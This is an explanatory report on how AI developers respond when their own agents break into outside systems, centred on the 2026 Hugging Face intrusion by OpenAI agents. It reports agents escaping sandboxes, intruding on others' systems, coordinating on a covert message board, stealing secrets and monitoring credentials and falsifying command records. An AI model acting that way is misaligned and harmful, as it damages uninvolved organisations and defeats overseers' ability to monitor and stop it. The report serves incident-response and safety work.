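# Incident response after an AI model breaches external services: deactivation, access cut-off and notifying affected owners

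## The situation a developer faces when its own model breaks into someone else's systems

Incident response is the work of detecting a break-in to a computer system, stopping it, repairing the damage and telling the people affected. Security teams developed their methods for intruders from outside. In 2026, several AI developers had to respond after their own models broke into the systems of uninvolved organisations during tests and training.

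The best-documented case began in July 2026 at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The company was running an evaluation, a test of what a model can do, in which its models had to find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, using tools to act on computers over many steps. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents got past the controls blocking their internet access, found login credentials that users of other services had left exposed online, and looked for the test's solutions at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before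 it knew whose AI system had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

### Basic terms

A model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run as many copies of the model as their computers can handle. Developers periodically save the weights during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A developer may have many checkpoints of one model in storage, so "switching the model off" covers both the running copies and the files that someone could use to start new ones. Two OpenAI models took part in the July intrusion. An internal research prototype that the company never intended to release did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model, did some.

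Both models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in OpenAI's public products. This was deliberate, because a developer has to remove them to measure the most a model can do. Protection then depends on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI's sandbox left open a single controlled service for installing software, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw in it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a simpler failure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

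A service owner operates the service that the model entered, and an account holder is a customer with an account on that service. A break-in can affect one without the other. OpenAI's agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise the platform itself. OpenAI distinguishes account-level compromise, the misuse of one customer's account, from platform-level compromise, which gives access to the provider's own systems. The Hugging Face compromise was platform-level. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI also reported that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the same incident.

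### The ordinary response cycle

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose model of incident response many organisations follow. The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident review. This suited a time when incidents were rare and a team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 edition divides the work into six functions.

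Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation, which includes deciding in advance who has the authority to disconnect or shut down a system. Detect, Respond and Recover are the response itself. Learning takes place throughout all six, because lessons left until the end of a two-month recovery come too late for the next incident.

In incident response, containment means preventing the incident from spreading, for example by cutting a machine off from the network or halting a program. Eradication then removes what the intruder left behind or could use to return, such as malicious software, hijacked user accounts and the flaws that let the intruder in. Recovery restores normal operation and confirms that systems are working normally. The order matters because an intruder who still holds a working password can break into a restored server again.

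Hugging Face went through this cycle as an ordinary victim. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. The company fixed the weaknesses in its dataset processing that had let the intruder in, removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. To reconstruct what had happened, it used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which by its own estimate took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator quoting attack commands from an attacker, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines.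 Throughout, Hugging Face did not know who the intruder was and could not stop the intruding agents at their origin.

NIST's definition of an incident covers an intrusion by an AI model, because it depends on whether something endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", regardless of the attacker's intentions. But Nelson and colleagues write for the organisation under attack. They briefly address the reverse case, recommending that an organisation take it seriously when an outsider reports that one of its systems is attacking theirs.

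### What changes when the developer is the source

At first, OpenAI did not know whether it was a victim of the break-in or the source of it. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, but the responders saw nothing to connect it with Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. The next day, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on another service, and they called Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies could then see that they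 were probably investigating the same incident.

The agents had also attacked OpenAI, gaining administrator control over part of its research infrastructure. The company therefore had to rebuild its own machines while finding out what its models had done elsewhere. The activity inside OpenAI set off the alert, so the company might have taken longer to find the agents if they had attacked only outside targets.

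A developer also has records of the attack that victims lack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July but could not tell from them which model was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The developer's transcripts can include the task the agent received, the commands it sent to every target and the reasoning it wrote down. Anthropic was able to establish from such reasoning that one of its models had recognised a target as real and kept attacking it. These transcripts help only once someone reads them. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but the company did not find them until July, in a review it began after OpenAI's announcement.

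The developer's record is also incomplete. It ends roughly where the victim's systems begin, and the victim knows far better what a stolen key opens or whose data a file contains. The first public accounts of the July attack did not match. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset.

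The developer can also stop the intruder. It controls the computers on which the model runs, so by ending the runs it can halt the model's activity against every victim at once, including victims it has not yet identified. An ordinary response team cannot do this, and Nelson and colleagues take it as given that an organisation has no direct control over its adversary's methods.

Stopping the model contains the incident but leaves most of the eradication undone. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Stopping the model would not have stopped the package. OpenAI's agents likewise left credentials and attack code in other people's accounts. The developer has no more permission to enter those systems than its model had, so it has to tell the owners, who have to do the cleanup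 themselves.

Many affected owners will not know that they need to respond. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In an ordinary breach, the victim finds out first and then warns its customers and the authorities. Here the developer has to warn the victim, and until it does, the victim will keep relying on passwords that someone else has copied.

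The developer's response is harder because it may want evidence from the intruder, which is its own model. Ordinary responders sometimes let an attacker continue for a while, even steering it into a sandbox, to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues advise them to consult the legal department first and warn that the attacker may use the delay to compromise more systems. In an ordinary breach, those systems often belong to the victim that chose to wait, whereas a developer that waits puts other people's systems at risk.

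The developer also has more reason to wait. It paid to train the model and ran the test to learn what the model could do, and a successful break-in at a real company is very informative. Stopping can also delay other work, and OpenAI said its first controls after the incident slowed its research. Keeping a dangerous model can be justified, because investigators may need to query it. Anthropic discussed a review in which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would be able to run the models concerned. OpenAI kept its research prototype in encrypted storage, which is defensible for the same reason. But the developer still has a conflict of interest, because it decides how long the model runs, who may study it afterwards and how much the victims are told, and each of those decisions affects its own costs and reputation.

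### The cases of 2026

The July intrusion turned out to be one of a series. *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) relays a New York Times report on four earlier OpenAI episodes. The agents were doing routine data gathering and had not been told to test anyone's security, but they looked for other ways in when a website blocked them. One attempt succeeded, against a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (Associated Press, 2026) followed two days later. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two of the new cases critical and had taken months to discover them. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) covers the same disclosure.

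Reports also describe cases involving other developers' models. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) mentions an admission by Meta but gives no dates or victims. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a fourth Anthropic incident. It also says the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 actions in which Anthropic and OpenAI models used social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information). The case involving Google's Gemini differs because Google was not running the model. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the research firm Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task, and about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI could not independently confirm which model the agents used.

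| Model and operator | Activity (2026) | Whom it affected | Disclosed or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | from April | three unnamed organisations | 30 July, Anthropic |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | no date given | an unnamed third party and one of its users | by September, Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI | 25–28 May | University of New Mexico digital library and Data USA (attempts) | 24 September, Hensley |
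| OpenAI | 18–21 June | Medicare statistics service; Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (attempt) | 24 September, Hensley |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; account holders on other services | 21 July, OpenAI |
| OpenAI | no date given | several US government websites | by 26 September, Associated Press |
| OpenAI | months before disclosure | operators of data portals; owner of a cryptocurrency wallet | by 16 October, Kovacs |
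| Anthropic and OpenAI models, UK AI Security Institute | no date given | not named | August, Hindustan Times |
| Meta | no date given | not named | by 16 November, KPBS |
| Google's Gemini, Trajectory Labs | from 20 October | Epoch AI | by 16 November, AndreyEx |

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion eight days after it ended, the shortest interval among the dated cases, and the victim had already disclosed it by then. The Medicare intrusion became public after 98 days, and Anthropic's earliest incidents after about three months or more. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that disclosure comes faster when the victim has noticed something.

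The problem has since spread beyond large developers. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes how an AI security tool that a lone researcher was testing left its test environment and, from 25 October, stole customer data from WorkOS, a US technology company. An employee noticed unusual load five days later. The researcher came forward and handed over technical evidence, which WorkOS and an outside forensic firm checked.

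The list is almost certainly incomplete. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 such incidents public. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. IBTimes UK notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. A loss of control can end without reaching anyone else's systems. On 18 November, for example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

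## Recognising the incident and deciding who can stop it

A developer can stop its own model only after someone recognises what it is doing and has the authority to act. At OpenAI, staff or monitoring tools noticed signs of trouble four times before responders shut down the evaluation on 19 July, and three of these came before the agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems. The table uses dates from OpenAI's technical report and compares the time of each warning with two events: 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server, and 17:37 UTC on 19 July, when responders began stopping the runs.

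| Warning (2026) | First leak of Hugging Face secrets | Start of the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Late May (counted from 26 May): unauthorised messages and internet access | about 45 days later | about 54 days later |
| 27 June: alert about a port sweep | about 14 days later | about 22 days later |
| 5 July, 19:50 UTC: security incident opened | 5 days 9 hours later | 13 days 22 hours later |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC: alert about unusual account activity | 8 days 7 hours earlier | 5 hours 34 minutes later |

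### The four warnings

OpenAI set up many of its training tasks for each agent to work alone, but the agents shared access to Artifactory, the software-installation service that the sandbox left open. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI reports that around that time an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. The report does not identify the team or describe what it did with the information.

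The team may not have found the behaviour very remarkable, because researchers often see models cheat. Most of the cheating that OpenAI found in training was looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history, and the company notes that developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut. A note asking for a missing file was more serious, though it could be mistaken for the same kind of cheating. It meant that runs OpenAI regarded as separate could share what they had learned, including ways to reach the internet.

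On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep inside OpenAI's research systems. A port sweep is a systematic check of which services on a network accept connections, and intruders often start with one. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, the hacking test that later led to the July intrusion. They found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. The day before, agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The responders apparently missed these accounts, since OpenAI first mentions discovering an unauthorised account in its description of 5 July. From 29 June the agents were running their own commands on the service.

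Nobody outside OpenAI knows the reasons for the advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report contains essentially no reasoning from its employees. The responders probably thought that knowing where the activity came from was enough to explain it. An alert about attack-like behaviour can look like a hacking test working normally, and security teams routinely close alerts that they trace to authorised testing. But OpenAI had authorised attacks only on the assigned targets, and neither the message board nor the route through the network was part of the exercise.

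The warning of 5 July came while responders were restoring Artifactory, which heavy use by the agents had made unavailable late the previous evening. They found an unauthorised account, altered settings and the agents' scripts, and recognised that someone or something had taken administrator control. They responded as they would to an ordinary security fault. They rebuilt the service, blocked the known weakness and let the cyber evaluations resume on 7 July, but took no action on the models that had found the weakness.

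According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know of the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. On-call responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days earlier, so a gap between research and security alone cannot easily explain this. The incident-response staff had also failed to share the information among themselves.

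OpenAI describes no further internal alert until 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a tool flagged unusual account activity around Artifactory. The agents' work inside Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. Although the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs. At about 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Shortly before 16:00 they took full control of an underlying machine. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent solved its exercise at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

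Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the May sighting and the June alert as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post, published the same day, says that they "should" have. "Should" is fairer, because by 27 June responders already had evidence that agents were breaking the isolation on which the test's safety depended.

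Commercial pressure may have contributed. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* republishes a New York Times report about two employees who had told executives, months before the intrusion, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw their messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. If the account is accurate, the on-call staff in June were working for executives who wanted the tests to keep moving, and stopping one would have taken some courage.

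### Who may stop a run

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will base the response more on what a model has done and less on how alarming it looks to whoever sees it. The triggers OpenAI names include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. The messages the internal team saw in May would have been enough to meet the trigger for unauthorised coordination.

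Reports from employees will go through the same process as automated alerts. This addresses the failure in May, when people noticed the problem but it was not escalated. The protocol will also specify which teams must take part, including security and safety staff. On 5 July, security responders could see how the agents had entered Artifactory, but understanding why separate agents were cooperating required people who knew how OpenAI had trained them.

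OpenAI says it will clarify who decides to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve restoration. NIST's guidance treats deciding who can shut down a system as part of preparation. The June episode shows the need for this, because the report says that on-call staff "advised" against stopping but does not say whom they advised or whether anyone else was supposed to decide.

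There is a good argument for having different people decide when to stop the agents and when to restart them. A single on-call responder can be allowed to stop them at any hour, because a mistaken stop loses some working time and is easy to reverse. A mistaken restart can put other people's systems back within the agents' reach, so that decision should go to someone senior who does not need the test results and has heard from every team involved. OpenAI lets paged responders end an experiment after the most severe alerts, but its August documents do not say who may approve a restart.

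### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI's new time limits rely on software that monitors the models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the commands, the sequence of actions as a whole and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many current models write out before they act. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

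OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting concerning activity. If the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This allows about an hour between detection and pause, not counting any time before the monitor detects the activity.

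If the alert had received the highest priority, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 on 19 July, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. The alert might have received a lower priority, because at first it showed only odd account activity, and responders connected it with ExploitGym later.

The more important change is to the default when responders are unsure. On 27 June they saw no sufficient reason to stop the run, so it continued. Under the new rule it would stop unless they had a sufficient reason to let it continue. The rule's effect then depends largely on what counts as a false alarm. The June alert was accurate, because agents were sweeping the network. If responders may dismiss an alert because the activity comes from a hacking test, they could make the same decision again under the new rule. An alarm should count as false only if the forbidden activity did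 not take place.

OpenAI is also building infrastructure to end an evaluation automatically if paged staff do not respond within "a short period of time", though it does not say how long. Separate tools will let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. OpenAI's stated long-term goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would also remove the half-hour of deliberation.

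An automatic stop that triggers when nobody answers a page is worth having, but it would not have changed the events of June or July. Staff responded to the alert of 27 June, investigated it and found the cause, but then made the wrong decision.

A shutdown mechanism must also keep working when an agent controls the machines around it. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, a safety transparency lead who left OpenAI, pointed to a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. The article gives no technical details. The theft of monitoring credentials on 19 July suggests one way this could happen, since an agent with a safety system's credentials may be able to interfere with it. The safest design keeps the monitor and the shutdown tool on separate machines, with credentials that the agents cannot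 reach.

### Would the present monitor have caught it?

Before the July intrusion, OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, but not on the evaluations where the intrusion began. It had focused this monitoring on training runs and internal use of its most advanced models, which it says it considered the highest-risk work. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a newer and stronger model, the requirement covers every use with tools.

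OpenAI claims that its current system, had it been running at the time, would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on an examination of the agents' transcripts on OpenAI's premises, gives some support to this claim. It found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. Many of the agents wanted to falsify the record of their commands, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so a monitor that reads reasoning would have had plenty of evidence to find.

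Still, the claim rests on a test that OpenAI ran on its own records after it knew what they contained. For its retrospective reviews, it had improved the monitor's recall, the share of real cases that a monitor catches, on the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. OpenAI reports no comparison with a monitor that lacked this tuning. A monitor tuned to one attack will probably do well on that attack, but this is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. A better test would use incidents unknown to the people who tuned the monitor. It would also measure how often the monitor raises an alarm over harmless runs, because a monitor that flagged every run would also have caught the July agents.

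The monitoring claim also lacks outside confirmation. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their work did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but does not say that the monitoring claim was one of them.

Even if the claim is true, an alert "more than a day" before the first leak from Hugging Face might have been too late for other people. The agents first ran code in the Modal customer's application at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, 44 hours before that leak. That evening they began storing material in an account belonging to a user of another service. An alert 30 hours before the leak would fit OpenAI's statement but would have come after both events. It could have come earlier, since the agents had regained internet access on 8 July, but OpenAI does not say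 when it would have come or which action would have triggered it.

The claim also concerns a page, and a page stops nothing. An alert had reached the responders two weeks before the breach.

### False alarms and the cost of waiting

A rule that favours pausing will sometimes interrupt harmless work. The ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues. Suppose there were 50,000 and a monitor wrongly reported one in 10,000 as a severe case. Staff would receive five false pages, with half an hour to disprove each. People who get many such pages start to dismiss them, and may then dismiss a real one. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

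The July attack, however, grew quickly. More than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours of its first message, and Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 participants by 13 July. On 11 July, after a second agent reproduced a way of extracting data from Hugging Face, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to use it. About 700 agents took part in the attack in total. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents went from first running code in a single server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so a team that leaves an alert until the next working day can miss the whole escalation.

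Let *C* be the harm from a needless pause, *L* the additional harm if a real intrusion continues, and *p* the probability that an alarm is real. Pausing is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1 percent, so staff should pause even if 98 of every 100 alarms are false.

The ratio is invented, but the calculation shows why OpenAI is right to ask for conclusive proof that an alarm is false. A responder who thinks an alert is "probably just the test" may well be correct but should still pause. If a developer counts only its own losses in *L* and leaves out Hugging Face's, its threshold will be higher and it will wait longer before pausing.

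Unlike false alarms, missed cases produce no alert for staff to review. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases its monitoring misses in open-ended real use. Staff therefore cannot assume a run is safe because there was no alert, and a colleague's report still deserves attention.

### The June alert in a severity table

A severity table turns these considerations into instructions that on-call staff can follow under pressure. OpenAI announced severity levels in its report but did not list them, so the table below is illustrative and uses the company's published triggers and time limits where they exist.

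| Level | What staff or monitors observe | Immediate response | Who may stop the run, and who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent cheats within its own sandbox | Record it and review it later | The research team decides both |
| 2 | An agent probes systems outside its task | Alert security within 30 minutes and investigate while the run continues | On-call security stops; the research team restarts with security's agreement |
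| 3 | Agents coordinate without permission, or one gets past an internal boundary | Page safety, security and research; pause within 30 minutes unless the alarm is false | Any paged responder stops; a senior decision-maker restarts after all three teams have reported |
| 4 | An agent reaches the internet without permission, or enters a system belonging to someone else | Stop all runs of the model at once and start looking for affected owners | Any paged responder stops; company leadership restarts |

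The port sweep of 27 June starts at level 2. Security staff investigate while the run continues, and soon trace the sweep to ExploitGym. This identifies the run they may have to stop but does not lower the level, because the agents had no permission to explore OpenAI's network.

Then the responders find the message board, which shows that agents meant to work separately are coordinating. Either this or the agents' use of Artifactory to reach other systems is enough to put the incident at level 3. All three teams receive a page. The board rules out a false alarm, so the run has to pause within half an hour. If the page also reaches someone who knows about the forbidden internet access in May, the incident moves to level 4 and every run of the model stops.

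This would have happened two weeks before Hugging Face lost its first secrets, although a pause alone might not have protected the company. On 5 July OpenAI went further than a pause, taking Artifactory offline and revoking the agents' credentials. But it let the evaluations resume on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July the agents were on the internet again. The restart condition at level 3 addresses that mistake, since it would have required the safety and research teams to account for the messages before the test reopened, even if the software had been repaired.

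## Stopping the runs and closing every route out

Ending a run stops its agents but doesn't remove the user accounts they created, the keys they copied, the programs they put on other machines or the files they put on other people's services. Responders have to find and remove all of these without destroying the evidence of what happened. OpenAI took each of the steps below in July 2026, though not always in this order.

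| Step | What it prevents | What responders lose if they act too early |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve logs and storage | Loss of the record through automatic deletion or the later steps | Nothing, though the agents keep working while responders copy |
| 2. Stop active runs | Further actions by the agents | The contents of memory, and sandbox files that disappear with the run |
| 3. Block new launches | New agents taking over from those that stopped | The chance to watch the behaviour happen again |
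| 4. Cut outbound network access | Leftover programs sending data or fetching instructions | Sight of the outside addresses those programs contact |
| 5. Revoke the agents' credentials | A return with copied passwords or keys | Signs of where else someone is using the copies |
| 6. Remove accounts and footholds | A return through something the agents created | Creation times and settings that show how the agents got in |
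| 7. Rebuild systems that nobody can trust | Survival of changes that nobody found | The original disks, and the chance to find a flaw before copying it into the new system |

### Speed and evidence

Preserving the logs should take minutes. Staff switch off automatic deletion and copy the logs to storage that the agents cannot reach. On 19 July the agents held credentials for OpenAI's security sensors, so logs on the affected machines were not safe.

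Investigators need network and server logs from outside the agent's sandbox as well as the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had at least once disguised the command it really ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Investigators can check such a claim only if they saved the outside logs too.

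Shutting down a running machine can destroy evidence, because its memory may hold keys and programs that were never saved to disk. After an ordinary break-in, responders therefore often disconnect a machine from the network but leave it on until they have copied its memory.

It is safer to stop the runs before cutting the network, or to do both at once. An agent that loses its connection may start looking for another way out, and these agents had already found routes that nobody at OpenAI knew about. OpenAI found that during training its models probed their surroundings particularly often when internet access or an expected tool was not working.

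Many cloud systems let responders freeze a virtual machine, copy its memory and disk, and then shut it down. A frozen agent can't act, so freezing is the best choice if it takes only a few minutes. If it fails or takes longer, responders should end the run and accept the loss of evidence. A developer loses less evidence this way than an ordinary victim would, because the transcripts survive the run.

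Waiting to stop the runs can also lose evidence. OpenAI's timeline for 19 July shows that pods and storage volumes created by agents were deleted at 17:11 UTC, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. (A pod is a group of programs that run together on a cluster of machines.) OpenAI does not say who deleted them. If the agents did, evidence was disappearing while the responders investigated.

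Blocking new launches is as urgent as stopping the active runs, because researchers start evaluations in batches. Wijk and colleagues found that many more agents joined the message board after OpenAI launched more batches on 10 and 11 July. If responders had ended only the runs active on 9 July, agents launched the next day could have read the notes on the board and carried on.

### The rebuild of 5 July

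On 5 July, OpenAI's responders rightly took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then also rightly removed the login that research workloads had shared, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators and restricted the requests agents could make. A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The same day, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

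The repair seemed to hold at first, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed at 12:56 on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. An agent reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July, when the rebuilt service had been online for less than 47 hours. By 16:01 that day, agents had started a new message board, using a different feature of Artifactory from the one that held the old board.

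The responders had closed the route they knew about, but the software had others. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, by the programmer Willison (2026), cites Artifactory release notes that credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. The agents may not have used all eight, because OpenAI says its models identified some vulnerabilities during its later review. But once agents have found one unknown flaw in a program, responders should expect them to find another. The failed requests of 6 July were weak evidence of safety, because they showed only that three attempts no longer worked.

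The rebuild also left the model unchanged. It wiped the old message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect, but the agents that built the new board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made Artifactory a more obvious choice for a message board. These agents could therefore try the same thing again without finding any old notes.

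OpenAI could have tested the repair before 7 July by letting a closely watched model attack the rebuilt service on a network with no physical connection to the internet. This test might well have exposed the remaining routes, since ordinary evaluation agents found one within a day of the restart. OpenAI is now developing tools that use its own models to regularly test the isolation of its research systems.

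### The containment of 19 and 20 July

On 19 July, responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC and started disabling the evaluation. Most of the cleanup followed in the first hours of 20 July. According to OpenAI, responders:

- ended six pods that models had created;
- disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for their message board;
- removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created;
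- blocked two of the methods by which agents had gained control.

An agent had created one administrator account at 16:48 on 19 July. Responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. Until then, any surviving program or agent with the login could have used it.

Later on 20 July, OpenAI made ExploitGym impossible to launch and removed it from its index of evaluations. It initially denied all outbound network access to workloads in the research environment where the agents had run, and required each workload to use a small virtual machine as its sandbox. It also deleted private connections to a web cache that had given some workloads controlled access to internet content. Finally, it blocked those workloads from using Artifactory and then removed the software from the environment.

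The network restrictions mattered partly because the 19 July shutdown covered only one evaluation, while OpenAI was using the same family of models for other work. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all of that family's workloads by 23 July, when it also locked the weights. Until then, the restrictions may have been the main thing keeping those models away from outside systems.

Responders also had to look for routes into OpenAI's systems. On 19 July the agents had used stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. These potentially exposed a limited part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Ending the run would not have closed this route, because a load balancer keeps working after the agent that created it has stopped. OpenAI added controls to prevent workloads from creating new public load balancers.

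Finally, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, then started a full rebuild of the cluster, the managed system that ran it, its database and its storage. The rebuild of 5 July had covered only one service. The broader rebuild was justified because the agents had become administrators of the whole cluster, and an administrator can alter the settings and records that responders would use to look for changes. Once intruders have had that much control, replacing a system is usually safer than inspecting it.

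### Keys and notes that outlast a run

The alert of 19 July came after agents had regained control of Artifactory using the service's signing key, which earlier agents had stolen on 13 July. A service uses its signing key to mark login credentials as genuine, so anyone who has the key can issue themselves new credentials. The earlier agents had left the key, and what someone would need to decrypt it, in a part of Artifactory's storage that agents could read without logging in.

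Six days later, agents from a different internal model found this material during a separate evaluation run and used it to become administrators again. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. These agents could issue new credentials whenever they needed them, so they did not have to keep a hidden program on the system.

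Stopping every agent on 13 July would not have prevented this if OpenAI had later restarted its evaluations with the same key in use. Nor would deleting the intruders' accounts, because the key could produce new credentials. Searching for copies of the key would have helped only if responders found them all, and OpenAI's investigation established that agents had also sent a signing key to an outside site. Replacing the key makes every copy useless, including any that responders have not found.

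Responders often hesitate to replace a signing key because doing so can log out every user and break automated work until staff issue new credentials. They may also not know it was stolen, as OpenAI apparently did not until after 19 July. The safest rule is to replace every key a compromised service held, even those with no sign of theft. The same rule applies to the 956 secrets agents read that afternoon.

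Agents can also reuse credentials that another company's agents left behind. In a post of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described UK AI Security Institute tests of models from OpenAI and one other developer. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that the other developer's agent had left publicly accessible. It also registered accounts with outside network providers, and such accounts can stay open after the run ends.

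The number of agents makes them harder to evict. A human intruder usually works from a limited set of machines, which defenders can identify and block. Hugging Face described thousands of actions spread across many short-lived sandboxes, with a control system that kept moving between public services. A sandbox may be gone before defenders can block it.

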